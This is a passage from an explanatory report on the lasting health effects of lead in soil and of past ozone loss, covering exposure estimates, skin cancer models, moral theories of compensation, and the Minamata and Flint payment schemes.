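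Suppose a child swallows 0.1 grams a day of soil containing 400 micrograms of lead per gram (400 mg/kg) and absorbs 30 per cent of the lead. The child then absorbs 400 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 12 micrograms a day. At 200 mg/kg the child absorbs 6 micrograms a day, and at 80 mg/kg, 2.4 micrograms. The soil intake and absorption rate are round numbers for illustration, and both vary a lot. A child who swallows three times as much soil gets three times the dose, and lead in some soils dissolves less readily in the gut.

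The effect of a given amount of soil lead on blood lead is quite uncertain. *The Mechanisms of Lead Toxicity in Living Organisms*, a review, describes a study of 38 homes in Philadelphia in which each additional 1,000 mg/kg of lead in soil was associated with an additional 1.3 µg/dL in children's blood. California set its screening level for homes at 80 mg/kg on the assumption that this concentration could raise a child's blood lead by 1 µg/dL, about ten times the Philadelphia rate. The difference is partly deliberate, because California's figure is a 90th-percentile estimate meant to protect heavily exposed children, while the Philadelphia figure is an average. But soil lead explained only 23 per cent of the variation in blood lead among the Philadelphia children, and the sample was too small to settle the question.

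### Evidence that the old lead still reaches people

In many American cities, children's blood lead peaks in late summer and early autumn, when the soil is dry, and *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan* reports that lead in the air also peaks in summer and autumn. Laidlaw and colleagues compared monthly averages from over 32,000 blood tests in Indianapolis, Syracuse and New Orleans with soil moisture, airborne dust, wind and temperature. In all three cities, blood lead was lower in months with wetter soil, with correlations of −0.41, −0.75 and −0.47. Their full models explained 87, 61 and 59 per cent of the variation between months.

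Those percentages probably overstate how well weather predicts blood lead. The Indianapolis model had only 36 monthly averages to fit but included the weather variables, combinations of them and separate terms for six calendar months. The soil moisture figures came from a station about 110 miles away. In Syracuse, a mobile clinic tested children in high-lead areas from May to September, which would raise the summer average regardless of the weather, at least until testing became more general in 1996. Children also play outside more in summer, which would make dry soil less important, but much of the extra lead would still come from the ground.

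Lead isotopes can identify the source more directly, although not in the United States, where petrol companies mixed lead from many mines. Two years after leaded petrol ended, the lead in the blood of adults in Yerevan, Armenia, had the same mix of isotopes as the lead in contaminated soil. Laidlaw and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that people were taking in lead from soil. But the adults' bones would have stored petrol lead with the same mix of isotopes and could have been releasing it into their blood.

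Lead left in city soil and road dust can get back into the air. Resongles and colleagues (2021), in *Strong evidence for the continued contribution of lead deposited*, measured lead isotopes in airborne particles collected in London between 2014 and 2018 and found that they matched the city's road dust and topsoil. They estimated that leaded petrol, which Britain had stopped selling by 1999, supplied between 32 ± 10 and 43 ± 9 per cent of the lead in the air. The estimate assumes only two sources, which is a simplification because, as the researchers note, the isotopes of different sources increasingly overlap. *Urban Airborne Lead* used X-rays to identify the chemical form of the lead on 20 air filters from El Paso, Texas, and concluded that most of it came from local soil.

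The amounts are small, however. Lead in central London's air fell from 500–600 nanograms per cubic metre in the 1980s to about 20 in 2000 and 8 in the summer of 2018, according to Imperial College London's *Lead from leaded petrol persists in London air despite '90s ban*. Petrol accounts for at most 3 or 4 of those 8 nanograms. A child who breathes 10 cubic metres a day would inhale around 0.03 micrograms of lead from petrol, hundreds of times less than the 12 micrograms in the example above. Resuspended lead probably exposes people more through dust on floors and hands than through the air they breathe. Resongles told Imperial that the health effects were not yet known.

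The most detailed record of lead in both soil and blood comes from New Orleans. Mielke and colleagues sampled soil in the same 44 census tracts (census-defined neighbourhoods) in three surveys between 1998 and 2017, and compared its lead levels with the state's blood tests of children aged six and under.

| | First survey | Second survey (2006) | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil lead, median tract (mg/kg) | 200 | 129 | 82 |
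| Soil lead, 75th percentile of tracts (mg/kg) | 525 | 359 | 256 |
| Children's blood lead, median tract (µg/dL) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.4 |

Hurricane Katrina flooded much of the city in 2005, between the first and second surveys. Potera (2010) reports in *LEAD* that the storms covered the contaminated soil with clean sediment, and that the number of sites above 400 mg/kg fell from 15 of 46 to 6. But soil and blood lead fell by similar amounts in tracts that did not flood, so the sediment cannot be the whole explanation.

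The parallel decline in soil lead and blood lead does not prove that cleaner soil lowered the children's blood lead, because blood lead was falling across the country, the surveys covered different children, and the hurricane changed who lived in the city. The comparison between neighbourhoods is better evidence. *Soil Lead and Children's Blood Lead Disparities* reports that children in the tracts with the most lead in their soil also had the highest blood lead, both before the storm and a decade after it. Lead paint may explain part of this pattern, since old houses and contaminated soil tend to occur together.

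### American guidance for soil at home

EPA has changed its guidance on lead in soil twice since the start of 2024. The guidance sets a screening level, above which officials should investigate further, and a removal management level, which is at least as high and helps them decide which properties to deal with first.

| Period | Screening level (mg/kg) | Removal management level (mg/kg) |
|---|---|---|
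| Before January 2024 | 400 | 400 |
| From January 2024 | 200, or 100 if the child had other sources of lead | 200 |
| From October 2025 | 200 | 600 |

EPA's *Residential Lead Directive for CERCLA Sites* (2025) explains why the agency changed its soil lead guidance a second time. The agency found that two screening levels led to inconsistent decisions, and that 100 mg/kg was below the background level in many cities and old mining areas. Using the same number for screening and removal also left officials unable to rank properties. Regional offices now aim for no more than a 5 per cent chance that a child's blood lead will exceed 5 µg/dL. That target is looser than the 3.5 µg/dL at which US health officials now recommend follow-up.

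In a February 2026 letter, the National Center for Healthy Housing (2026) asked EPA to return the removal level to 200 mg/kg. It argued that children living with soil between 200 and 600 mg/kg would lose the interim protection they used to have while a clean-up was being planned. EPA's answer, in effect, is that neither number is a clean-up standard and that each site gets its own. Both positions can be correct, because a site's final clean-up may take years and a two-year-old may be exposed throughout that time.

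The guidance also covers only certain contaminated sites, chiefly those in Superfund, the federal clean-up programme. Most households with lead in their soil live elsewhere. In *One in Four US Households Likely Exceed New Soil Lead Guidance Levels*, Filippelli, Dietrich and colleagues (2024) analysed 15,595 soil samples, mostly from volunteers. Nearly a quarter exceeded 200 mg/kg, and from this they estimated that about 29 million households have soil above that level. They estimated that nearly 50 million have soil above 100 mg/kg.

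The team called these rough estimates preliminary. Four cities (New Orleans, South Bend, Indianapolis and Chicago) supplied 91 per cent of the samples, some up to fifteen years old. The share above 200 mg/kg was 53 per cent in Chicago and 9 per cent around South Bend, so the national figure depends heavily on which cities took part. Even if the true number were half as large, it would far exceed what Superfund can clean up.

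### Places the national average hides

The share of American children under six with more than 10 µg/dL of lead in their blood fell from over 80 per cent in 1976 to just under 2 per cent in 2002, but in many cities it still commonly exceeded 15 per cent, according to Frazer (2008), in *Children's Health*. These figures are consistent, since the national rate would be about 2 per cent if a tenth of children lived where the rate was 15 per cent and the rate elsewhere was 0.6 per cent.

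Black families and poor families are more likely to live in those places. In Greensboro, North Carolina, lead in the soil beside houses was 19 per cent higher for every 25 per cent rise in the share of Black residents, according to the review that describes the Philadelphia homes. *Lead Pollution, Demographics, and Environmental Health Risks* found that Philadelphia postal districts with more child poverty and more minority residents had more children with raised blood lead. Filippelli and colleagues name redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods, among the causes.

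The choice of screening level can also determine whether a place appears to have a lead problem. EPA once declined to add a former metal works in Huntington Park, Los Angeles, to the Superfund list, partly because only 13 per cent of nearby soil samples exceeded 400 mg/kg. *Community-engaged analysis of soil lead contamination near a historical metallurgy facility* later found 7.7 per cent of samples above that level, but 57.2 per cent above 200 mg/kg and 85.7 per cent above California's screening level of 80 mg/kg. In Altadena, also near Los Angeles, EPA tested 100 lots after clearing debris from the 2025 Eaton fire and declared the clean-up a success because 95 were below its screening level. *Feds declare Eaton fire was a cleanup success. Their testing shows otherwise* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that 17 lots were above California's level and one had 705 mg/kg. Some of that lead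 may have been there before the fire.

### Digging it up or covering it

Replacing the soil in a yard costs $10,000 to $30,000 per home, according to Filippelli and colleagues. For 29 million homes, the total would be $290 billion to $870 billion, although the paper gives $1.2 trillion as the upper figure. Careless digging can also spread contaminated dust to the neighbours.

Omaha, Nebraska, has the largest residential lead site in the Superfund program, after a lead smelter and other factories polluted the city for over a century. ProPublica's *Lead Contamination Is Still a Problem in Omaha* reports that EPA had cleaned more than 13,000 properties there by the end of 2015. The share of children with high blood lead has since dropped a great deal, as it has nationally, but remains above the national average. ProPublica's *More Than Half the Homes in East Omaha Have Unsafe Lead Levels* reports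 that 208 of the 388 homes its reporters tested had more than 100 mg/kg of lead in their soil. Among the tested yards that EPA or the city had already cleaned, a tenth were still above the 400 mg/kg that qualifies a yard for clean-up. EPA had been discussing an expansion of the clean-up that could have included nearly 27,000 properties before it raised the removal level in October 2025.

Covering the soil is far cheaper. Filippelli and colleagues estimate that a strip one yard wide around a house, where lead is usually highest, needs at least 10 cubic yards of clean soil or mulch at $10 to $50 each, or $100 to $500 for the material. If people later dig through the cover and mix 10 inches of clean soil with 10 inches of contaminated soil, the lead concentration still falls by roughly half. But the owner has to maintain the cover, and a tenant may have no say in that.

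There is little direct evidence on how much either method lowers children's blood lead. Mielke and colleagues cite a Cochrane review, a systematic summary of trials. It found that education and household cleaning did not work for children already exposed, and that there was too little data to judge soil removal. The case for cleaning up soil therefore depends mainly on how lead gets from the ground into children's mouths and on the neighbourhood comparisons.

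## Skin cancers from past ozone loss

The extra ultraviolet light from ozone loss ends when the ozone layer recovers, but the mutations it caused stay in people's skin and can lead to cancer decades later. In models, the number of extra skin cancers therefore peaks around the middle of this century.

### From thinner ozone to a tumour

Ozone absorbs nearly all of the sun's UVC, the UV light with the shortest wavelengths, and most of its UVB (280 to 320 nanometres). It absorbs very little UVA, which has the longest wavelengths. A thinner ozone layer therefore mainly lets more UVB through. *Epidemiology of Skin Cancer* describes UVB as a well-established cause of the two most common skin cancers, basal-cell and squamous-cell carcinoma, with more cases at higher doses.

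Most people live far from the Antarctic ozone hole, and the ozone loss above them was small. Lee-Taylor, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Effects of Ozone-Depleting Substances on Ultraviolet Radiation and Skin Cancer Rates* that, at 35 degrees of latitude in the early 1990s, ozone was 3 to 4 per cent below its 1980 level and harmful UV was 4 to 5 per cent above its 1980 level.

DNA absorbs UVB strongly. The energy can fuse two neighbouring bases, the units of the genetic code, and distort the DNA strand. Skin cells cut out most of these faults and fill the gaps correctly. If a cell divides before this repair, it may copy the damaged stretch wrongly, creating a mutation that all its descendants inherit.

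Most mutations are harmless, but a few disable genes that restrain cell division, such as TP53. A cell with one of these mutations can leave more descendants than its neighbours, and each descendant may gain further mutations. A tumour usually needs several mutations in the same line of cells. UV light also suppresses the immune system, according to the review *A One Health Perspective on Cancer*, so the body may destroy fewer abnormal cells.

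Extra cases appear long after the extra UV, partly because a mutated cell can take decades to become a tumour. The risk also depends on the total dose over a lifetime, so the extra UV of the 1990s adds to the effect of the UV people received before and after it. Most of the people exposed then have yet to reach the ages when skin cancer is common. Someone who was ten in 1995 will be sixty-five in 2050.

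### The Dutch risk model

The Dutch National Institute for Public Health and the Environment developed the AMOUR model to estimate these delayed skin cancers. Van Dijk, Slaper and colleagues applied it to the whole world in *Skin Cancer Risks Avoided by the Montreal Protocol* (2013). They took ozone and cloud cover from a climate model and calculated the UV dose at the ground for each square of a world map. They added up the dose each age group had received since birth, converted it into a cancer rate and multiplied that by the local population.

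For squamous-cell carcinoma, the formula that converts dose into cancers is

Y(a) = b × φ(a)^c × a^(d − c)

Y(a) is the number of tumours per million people up to age a, and φ(a) is the total UV dose received by that age. The number of new cases at age a is Y(a) − Y(a − 1). The team chose the constant b so that the model reproduced Amsterdam's 1990 rates. The exponents c and d differ between cancers.

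| Cancer | c (effect of dose) | d (effect of age) | Amsterdam, 1990 (cases per million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-cell carcinoma | 1.4 ± 0.4 | 4.9 ± 0.6 | 900 |
| Squamous-cell carcinoma | 2.5 ± 0.7 | 6.6 ± 0.4 | 160 |
| Melanoma | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 4.7 ± 1.0 | 110 |

If the yearly dose never changes, Y(a) is proportional to dose^c × a^d. People who receive 1 per cent more UV every year of their lives then get about 2.5 per cent more squamous-cell cancers but only 0.6 per cent more melanomas. Age has a much stronger effect. By age seventy, a group of people will have had about thirty times (2^4.9) as many basal-cell cancers as they had by thirty-five.

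For basal-cell carcinoma and melanoma, the model also accounts for when people received each dose. It multiplies the dose received at age α by (a − α)^(d − c), the number of years since then raised to a power, which is 3.5 for basal-cell carcinoma. An extra dose in 1995 therefore causes roughly twelve times as many new basal-cell cancers a year in 2050 as in 2015, among people who live that long. This estimate omits the formula's factor for cumulative dose.

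The formula came from data on white people in Western Europe and the United States. To apply it elsewhere, van Dijk and colleagues reduced the dose according to skin colour, dividing it by about 26 for dark skin. They based this adjustment on cancer registries in many countries and allowed for the many cases that registries in poor countries miss.

To find the excess incidence, the team compared this projection with a "No Depletion" case, in which ozone and clouds stay at their 1960s averages. Both cases have the same ageing population, so the difference between them is not due to ageing, which alone would double skin cancer rates in Europe and the United States by 2100.

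The team also assumed that people's behaviour stays the same, so everyone receives a fixed fraction of the UV available where they live. This isolates the effect of the atmosphere, but sunbathing, clothing and outdoor work have changed, and van Dijk and colleagues think increased exposure probably explains the observed rise in skin cancer. The number of extra cases will be lower if people now protect themselves better than the model assumes, and higher if they spend more time in the sun.

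### Extra cases under the treaty

Even if every country complies fully with the Montreal Protocol and its amendments, excess skin cancer incidence peaks around the middle of the century. In the climate model, ozone over the northern hemisphere returns to its 1980 level about three decades earlier.

| Region | Extra skin cancers at the peak (per million people a year) |
|---|---|
| North-east Australia | 170 to 200 |
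| New Zealand | 100 to 150 |
| China | 90 to 120 |
| Mediterranean | 90 to 100 |
| South-western United States | 80 to 110 |
| Western Europe | 30 to 40 |
| Patagonia | 20 to 50 |
| Congo | −10 to 0 |

Extra cases caused by past ozone loss make up at most 4 per cent of all skin cancers in a region. In the Netherlands, with about 18 million people, the Western European rate would mean 540 to 720 extra cases a year. After the peak, excess incidence falls, largely because of population turnover.

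Australia and New Zealand have the highest rates. Van Dijk and colleagues attribute this to light skin, strong sun and long lives, which give UV damage more time to become cancer. They rule out the Antarctic ozone hole because ozone at those latitudes changed only modestly. Congo's figure is slightly negative because the climate model includes global warming, which also changes ozone and clouds.

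The European figure may be too low. In the climate model, cloud cover north of 50 degrees increases and blocks more UV, but measurements in Europe have shown the opposite trend. Ozone also recovers earlier in this model than in most others. The 2022 assessment put recovery over most of the world at about 2040, so people are probably receiving extra UV in the 2020s and 2030s that the model leaves out.

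Van Dijk and colleagues also estimated that the treaty would prevent about two million skin cancers a year worldwide by 2030, or 14 per cent of the cases expected without it. They got this figure by comparing two fixed atmospheres, one with about two and a half times as much ozone-destroying chlorine as the other. Without a treaty, chlorine would have built up gradually and the cancers would have followed decades later, so two million is probably too high for 2030.

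### Earlier and later estimates

AMOUR grew out of a 1996 analysis by Harry Slaper and colleagues, which used satellite measurements of ozone from 1979 to 1991. According to van Dijk and colleagues, the 1996 analysis projected that skin cancer incidence would quadruple by 2100 without a treaty and double under the original treaty of 1987. With the stricter amendments agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, the increase would peak at 10 per cent around 2060. Slaper's team estimated that the peak in Western Europe would be 25 to 147 extra cases per million a year. AMOUR's estimate of 30 to 40 is near the bottom of that range, partly because ozone recovers early in its climate model.

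A separate model from the US Environmental Protection Agency covers people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. Sasha Madronich and colleagues used it in 2021 to compare the amended treaty with no treaty. Hosansky (2021), in *Protecting the ozone layer is delivering vast health benefits*, reports their estimate that the treaty prevents 443 million skin cancers, 2.3 million skin cancer deaths and 63 million cataracts, more than 99 per cent of the potential harm. The remaining harm could still include as many as 4.5 million skin cancers.

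The percentage is so high partly because it comes from a comparison with a world without a treaty, where modeled UV levels triple by 2080. People would surely have spent less time in the sun long before then. The estimate of the remaining harm does not depend on this scenario because its baseline is the 1980 UV level.

In this model, everyone born between 1900 and 2040 has a higher risk of skin cancer and cataract, and those born between about 1950 and 2000 have the worst outcomes. A person born in 1900 was already eighty when substantial ozone loss began, while someone born in 1975 was a young adult when UV peaked and had decades left in which a tumour could develop. According to ACOM, the US atmospheric chemistry laboratory that helped to develop the model, people born after 2040 have no extra cases because UV returns to its 1980 level by the mid-2040s.

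Lee-Taylor and colleagues published a newer run of the same model in May 2026, for the United States and Australia. At the peak, several decades after the 1990s, they estimate about 0.5 per cent more cataracts, 1 per cent more melanomas and 5 per cent more squamous-cell cancers in both countries. (The paper's abstract gives the 5 per cent for basal-cell and squamous-cell cancers together, but its key points and the summary in ARPANSA's *Study investigates how ozone depletion affects UV related health effects* (2026) give it for squamous-cell cancers alone.)

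All three percentages correspond to a lifetime UV dose about 2 per cent higher. That increase is less than half the peak rise in yearly UV, because nobody spent a whole life under the thinnest ozone. For basal-cell cancer, the same extra dose would mean about 2.7 per cent more cases. The table applies these percentages to the model's number of American cases for 2020.

| Disease | US cases in the model, 2020 | Excess at the peak | Extra cases a year |
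|---|---|---|---|
| Basal-cell carcinoma | 720,000 | 2.7% | 19,000 |
| Squamous-cell carcinoma | 192,000 | 5% | 9,100 |
| Melanoma | 80,500 | 1% | 800 |
| Cataract | 1,080,000 | 0.5% | 5,400 |

These rough figures come to about 29,000 extra skin cancers a year, or 87 per million Americans, which is within AMOUR's range for the south-western United States. The true numbers at the peak would be higher because the population will be larger and older. The agreement with AMOUR is weak evidence that either model is right, because both use almost the same exponents for the effect of dose.

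These projections assume that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals keep falling as the treaty intends. According to *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026), the treaty exempts chemicals that manufacturers use up in making other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5 per cent escapes. If leaks of these chemicals delay the ozone layer's recovery, some people born after 2040 will also have a slightly higher risk of skin cancer.

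The United Nations has not yet updated its full assessment of the health effects. The executive summary of its 2026 ozone assessment is out, according to NOAA, but that assessment is mainly about the atmosphere. A different UN panel assesses the effects on health and the environment, and its members met in Copenhagen in August 2026 to work on their next report (Henrikson, 2026, *Ramboll hosts UNEP Environmental Effects Assessment Panel in Copenhagen*).

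### A factor of ten either way

The range of 30 to 40 extra cases per million a year for Western Europe covers only differences between locations. Slaper and colleagues randomly varied the parameters of the dose-effect formula and concluded that the true number could be from a tenth of the estimate to ten times as high, or between 3 and 400 for Western Europe.

An error in the formula would shift the estimates for different regions and scenarios in the same direction, so comparisons between them are more reliable than the estimates themselves. The late peak is also fairly reliable, since it follows from how skin cancer rises with age and when ozone was thinnest.

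Melanoma is the most dangerous of the three cancers and the hardest to estimate. An early study gave the error in its dose exponent as ±0.02, but van Dijk and colleagues raised this to ±0.4, because the original figure reflected only how well the curve fitted the data. A lifetime dose 2 per cent higher could therefore cause between 0.3 and 1.9 per cent more melanoma.

The American model's exponent for squamous-cell cancer comes from hairless mice, and its estimate of which wavelengths damage the lens of the eye comes from pigs. Van Dijk and colleagues left cataract out of AMOUR because they considered the link between dose and disease too uncertain.

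### Why cancer registries cannot show the extra cases

Melanoma was already rising quickly before ozone loss could have had much effect. *The relationship between skin cancers, solar radiation and ozone depletion*, a 1992 paper, reports that the rate in Queensland rose from 16.4 cases per 100,000 people in 1965 to 39.6 in 1979–80, and that melanoma rates were doubling every 10 to 12 years. At that pace, a 1 per cent excess equals about two months of ordinary growth.

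Cancer Council's *Climate change* lists ozone loss, sun-seeking behaviour and an ageing population as possible reasons for the rise in Australian skin cancer since the 1970s, and concludes that nobody knows how much each contributed. Changes in diagnosis make their contributions harder to separate, because doctors who check more skin find more cancers. Many registries do not record basal-cell or squamous-cell cancers, although these make up nearly all the extra cases.

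In Lee-Taylor and colleagues' comparison of the two countries, Australians are exposed to about 24 per cent more harmful UV than Americans, mainly because they live closer to the equator. On the model's exponents, this should give Australia 1.5 to 2 times the American rate of squamous-cell cancer, but the actual rate is 6 times as high. For basal-cell cancer, the expected ratio is at most 1.5 and the actual one is 5.7. Skin type, time in the sun and diagnosis probably account for much of the difference. If these factors can hide the effect of a 24 per cent difference in UV, they can easily hide that of a temporary 5 per cent rise.

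Unlike in Dunedin, researchers also have no less exposed group for comparison. The ozone layer thinned over whole countries at once, so neighbours of the same age received much the same extra UV. The evidence for these cancers therefore consists of measured ozone and UV, the known link between UV and skin cancer, and a calculation connecting them.

### Which of these injuries are permanent

Most of the extra cancers are treatable. Basal-cell cancers are rarely fatal but often come back, and The Nightly's *Skin cancer crisis* reports that researchers expect them to require more and more surgery. A tumour that a surgeon removes completely is not permanent harm, though the operation may leave a scar, often on the face. Squamous-cell cancers are more dangerous because they can spread. Lee-Taylor and colleagues cite estimates of about 56,000 deaths worldwide from basal-cell and squamous-cell cancers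 in 2019, almost as many as the 57,000 from melanoma in 2020.

In the model, melanoma killed 9,790 people in the United States in 2020 and other skin cancers killed 3,790. The exponents for deaths imply about 1 per cent more deaths from each, or around 140 extra deaths a year, compared with about 29,000 extra cancers. Roughly one in two hundred of the extra cancers would therefore be fatal. The exponents are very uncertain, so this figure is too.

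Counting years of life lost gives more weight to deaths than counting cases does. Van Dijk and colleagues estimate that at the mid-century peak, ozone loss will cause about 30 extra skin cancers a year per million Western Europeans, resulting in about 8 years of life lost. That averages three months per case, but most patients lose almost nothing and a few lose decades.

Surgery can cure a cataract, but Lee-Taylor and colleagues cite an estimate that cataracts caused the loss of 6.7 million years of healthy life worldwide in 2019. Only a small share of that loss is due to ozone depletion. Van Dijk and colleagues mention a warning in earlier work that cataracts caused by UV could become a critical problem in developing countries, where many people cannot get the operation.

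A surgeon can take out a tumour, but mutations remain in the surrounding skin, so a person who has had one basal-cell cancer is more likely than others to get another. This higher risk lasts even if every tumour is caught in time, because staying out of the sun prevents new mutations but does not repair the old ones.

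## Whether later recovery makes up for earlier victims

By 2100 the extra skin cancers from past ozone loss should be nearly gone, and so should the effect of leaded petrol on the average American IQ, in both cases mainly because the people who were harmed will have died. Under all the main rival moral theories, such a recovery does not make up for what happened to them, but the theories differ on whether benefits to other people could have justified the harm.

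### Counting whole lives

Utilitarians judge an outcome by adding up everyone's well-being. *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, compares this to visiting the dentist, where a sensible person accepts some pain now to avoid worse pain later. Utilitarians apply the same reasoning across different people, so harming some can be right if it prevents greater harm to others.

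On this view, a victim's loss still counts after the victim dies. In the town of 100 where lead lowered the IQ of 50 people by 4 points each, suppose the injured all live to seventy-five. If one point lost for one year counts as one point-year, the loss is 50 × 4 × 75, or 15,000 point-years. When the last injured person dies, the town's average IQ is back to normal, but the total loss is still 15,000. If doctors had instead cured all 50 at the age of forty, the average would also have returned to normal, but the loss would have been 8,000.

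A utilitarian can therefore blame the statistics, because blood lead, new cases and average IQ describe a population at one moment, while the utilitarian sum covers whole lives. Point-years are flawed too, because someone who dies from lead exposure at fifty adds fewer of them than someone who lives to seventy-five. A proper total would also count the 25 lost years.

Healthy children born after the ban on leaded petrol do not reduce the loss to those exposed earlier. A town that never used leaded petrol would have had healthy children too, so the later children's good health does not count in favour of having used it. For a utilitarian, a benefit from the pollution itself, such as cheaper fuel for millions of drivers, could outweigh the loss.

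### Gains to other people

John Rawls objected that utilitarians weigh gains and losses across a society by "conflating all persons into one". Someone who endures pain at the dentist gets the benefit of healthier teeth, but a child who lost IQ points to pollution from a busy road in 1971 gets nothing back when children born in 1995 lose none.

池田 (2010), *ロールズの功利主義批判と「人格の区分の重視」*, reads Rawls's objection to utilitarianism as mainly about justification. On this reading, utilitarians treat people as containers that an imaginary impartial observer fills with satisfactions, while ordinary morality lets each person ask for a justification that makes sense from their own standpoint. A recovery in the average does not give someone born in 1968 such a justification, whatever it means to younger people.

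In Robert Nozick's version, quoted in the 2005 post *Sacrifice and separate persons* on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, using one person for another's benefit fails to respect the fact that they are separate people. Nozick's version fits leaded petrol less well, because the damage to children was a side effect and was not needed to make engines run. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the differences between Rawls's and Nozick's theories to different ideas of what matters morally about being a person. Rawls's theory would probably give the injured a claim on public institutions, while Nozick's would probably give them a claim against whoever violated their rights.

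T. M. Scanlon's theory, contractualism, gives the separateness of persons even more weight, according to Philopedia's *Separateness of Persons*. Roughly, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Only objections that a single person could make on their own behalf count against a principle, so many small complaints do not add up to a large one. A child who loses 4 IQ points for life has a stronger complaint than any driver who would have to pay slightly more for petrol, however many drivers there are.

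Ozone depletion is a harder case for contractualism. Beforehand, each person faces a small extra risk of cancer, and so has only a weak complaint against someone who wants a refrigerator. Afterwards, somebody has a fatal melanoma and a very strong complaint, but nobody knows who that person is. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare the risks beforehand or the injuries afterwards. Utilitarians avoid this problem because they add up the expected deaths.

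The utilitarian R. M. Hare answered the separateness objection by arguing that equal concern for people means giving equal weight to their interests, as utilitarianism does. Philopedia describes a related reply, that the difference between persons may count morally against trade-offs without making them illegitimate. These replies answer the charge that utilitarians ignore victims. But counting someone's loss does not compensate them for it, so Rawls's objection still has force on that point.

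Prioritarians give a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is, so they would often help someone injured by lead before giving the same help to someone better off. *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* argues that their view still fails in much the same way as utilitarianism.

### People who would not otherwise have been born

People who complain about what others did usually assume that they would otherwise have been better off. Derek Parfit showed that this can be false for people conceived after the decision they complain about. In his example, a young girl decides to have a child now, although a child she had later would get a better start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, so her decision was not worse for the child she had, unless that child's life is worse than nothing. Parfit still thought we could believe that she should have waited.

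Derek Parfit applied the same reasoning to energy policy. A "Risky Policy" slightly raises the standard of living for two centuries but makes a later catastrophe more likely. The choice of policy also affects whom people have children with and when, so after long enough, the victims of the catastrophe are people who would never have existed under the safer policy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* concludes that an environmentally responsible choice very probably brings different, better-off people into existence instead of benefiting the same people. This is a problem only for those who think an act must make things worse for somebody to be wrong.

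The non-identity problem may apply to the decision to start selling leaded petrol in 1923. Someone born in 1968 might well not exist if companies had never added lead, because 45 years of slightly different lives could easily have changed who had children together. But by 1971 that person was a three-year-old living beside the road, and each further year of leaded petrol left them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If someone had already been conceived, the problem therefore does not weaken their complaint about the delay in banning lead.

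For most pollution, people can still reduce the harm after the victim is conceived, for example by covering contaminated soil. Ozone-depleting chemicals are a harder case because nobody can remove them from the air. Someone born in 1995 received extra UV because of chemicals that companies had released before then. Stricter rules in the 1970s would have reduced that UV, but they might also have changed who was born in 1995. It is hard to say how many people this affects.

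Utilitarians can say that the earlier policy was worse because people ended up worse off, whoever they were. But some impersonal theories like this imply what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one of excellent lives. Parfit also asked whether people discussing policy should pretend that the identity problem does not exist. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes him as saying that he would not want the problem to make anyone less concerned about the distant future.

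### One case in twenty-five

Even a patient with a clear moral complaint may be unable to show that the pollution caused their disease. The usual estimate is

probability of causation = excess cases ÷ all cases = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

where RR, the relative risk, is the rate of disease with the exposure divided by the rate without it. With the 4 per cent excess that van Dijk and colleagues give as the most for any region, about one patient in 25 would have a cancer due to ozone loss, and nobody can say which one. Extra UVB damages DNA in the same way as the UVB that would have reached the skin anyway.

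Looking for a single cause of each tumour can be misleading. Rothman and Greenland, in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe disease as the result of several component causes acting together. One person's tumour might have required fair skin, decades of ordinary sunlight and the extra UV.

Greenland (1999) warned in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that experts often present the excess fraction to courts as the probability of causation without qualification. The fraction misses some of the harm. If extra UV gives someone a tumour at sixty instead of at seventy, the lifetime number of cases does not rise, but the person loses ten healthy years.

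Some courts have used the formula as a threshold. Schachtman Law (2011), a defence lawyer's blog, quotes a 1982 American judgment about a swine flu vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease. The court held that a relative risk above two meets the burden of proof, because the vaccine then more likely than not caused a vaccinated patient's illness. The relative risk of skin cancer from ozone loss is about 1.04, so no patient could win under this rule.

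Suppose that 25 patients each have losses of $10,000 and that ozone loss caused one of the 25 cancers.

| Rule | Each patient gets | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pay only if causation is more likely than not | $0 | $0 |
| Pay in proportion to the probability of causation | $400 | $10,000 |
| Pay everyone in full | $10,000 | $250,000 |

Proportional payment makes the polluter pay the right total but gives the person who was harmed only 4 per cent of their loss. Full payment compensates that person fully but makes the polluter pay 25 times the cost of the harm.

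A scheme can also require strict proof of injury, as Japan's does for Minamata disease, which is mercury poisoning from seafood that a Chisso chemical factory had contaminated. Officials first recognized the disease in 1956. By March 2026 about 33,000 people in two prefectures had applied for certification and 2,284 had received it, according to MGR Online's *70 ปี โรคมินามาตะ บาดแผลพิษปรอทในญี่ปุ่นที่ยังไม่สิ้นสุด* (2026). Certified patients get at least 10 million yen (about $64,000) and their medical costs. The government tightened the criteria in 1977, then offered much smaller sums to uncertified patients in 1995 and 2009. Courts are still hearing claims, including one over a separate mercury poisoning in Niigata that was before the Tokyo High Court on 20 October 2026, according to しんぶん赤旗's *水俣被害者 救済早く* (2026).

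### Paying the children of Flint

The water settlement in Flint, Michigan, pays exposed children without requiring them to prove an injury, though adults must prove one, according to the State of Michigan's *Terms of Settlement*. In April 2014 an emergency manager switched the city to water from the Flint River. The city did not treat the water to prevent corrosion, so the water released lead from old pipes for 18 months, until Flint returned to Detroit's supply. The state and other defendants agreed to the settlement in 2020, and the original fund was $626.5 million, according to *First claims paid from $600 million Flint water crisis settlement fund* (Carmody, 2025).

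Children aged six or under at first exposure share 64.5 per cent of the Flint water settlement fund. *Flint Water Cases (FWC) Qualified Settlement Fund Categories, Monetary Awards* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020) lists their awards as multiples of an amount x, which depends on the number of successful claims.

| Evidence for a child aged six or under | Award |
|---|---|
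| Blood lead of at least 10 µg/dL, or bone lead of at least 10 µg/g | 2x |
| Blood or bone lead of 5 to 9.9, or a severe cognitive deficit | 1.5x |
| Blood or bone lead of 3 to 4.9, a milder deficit, premature birth or low birth weight | x |
| Blood or bone lead of 0.1 to 2.9, or formula made with Flint water | 0.5x |
| High lead in the home's water, or a lead or galvanized steel supply pipe | 0.2x |
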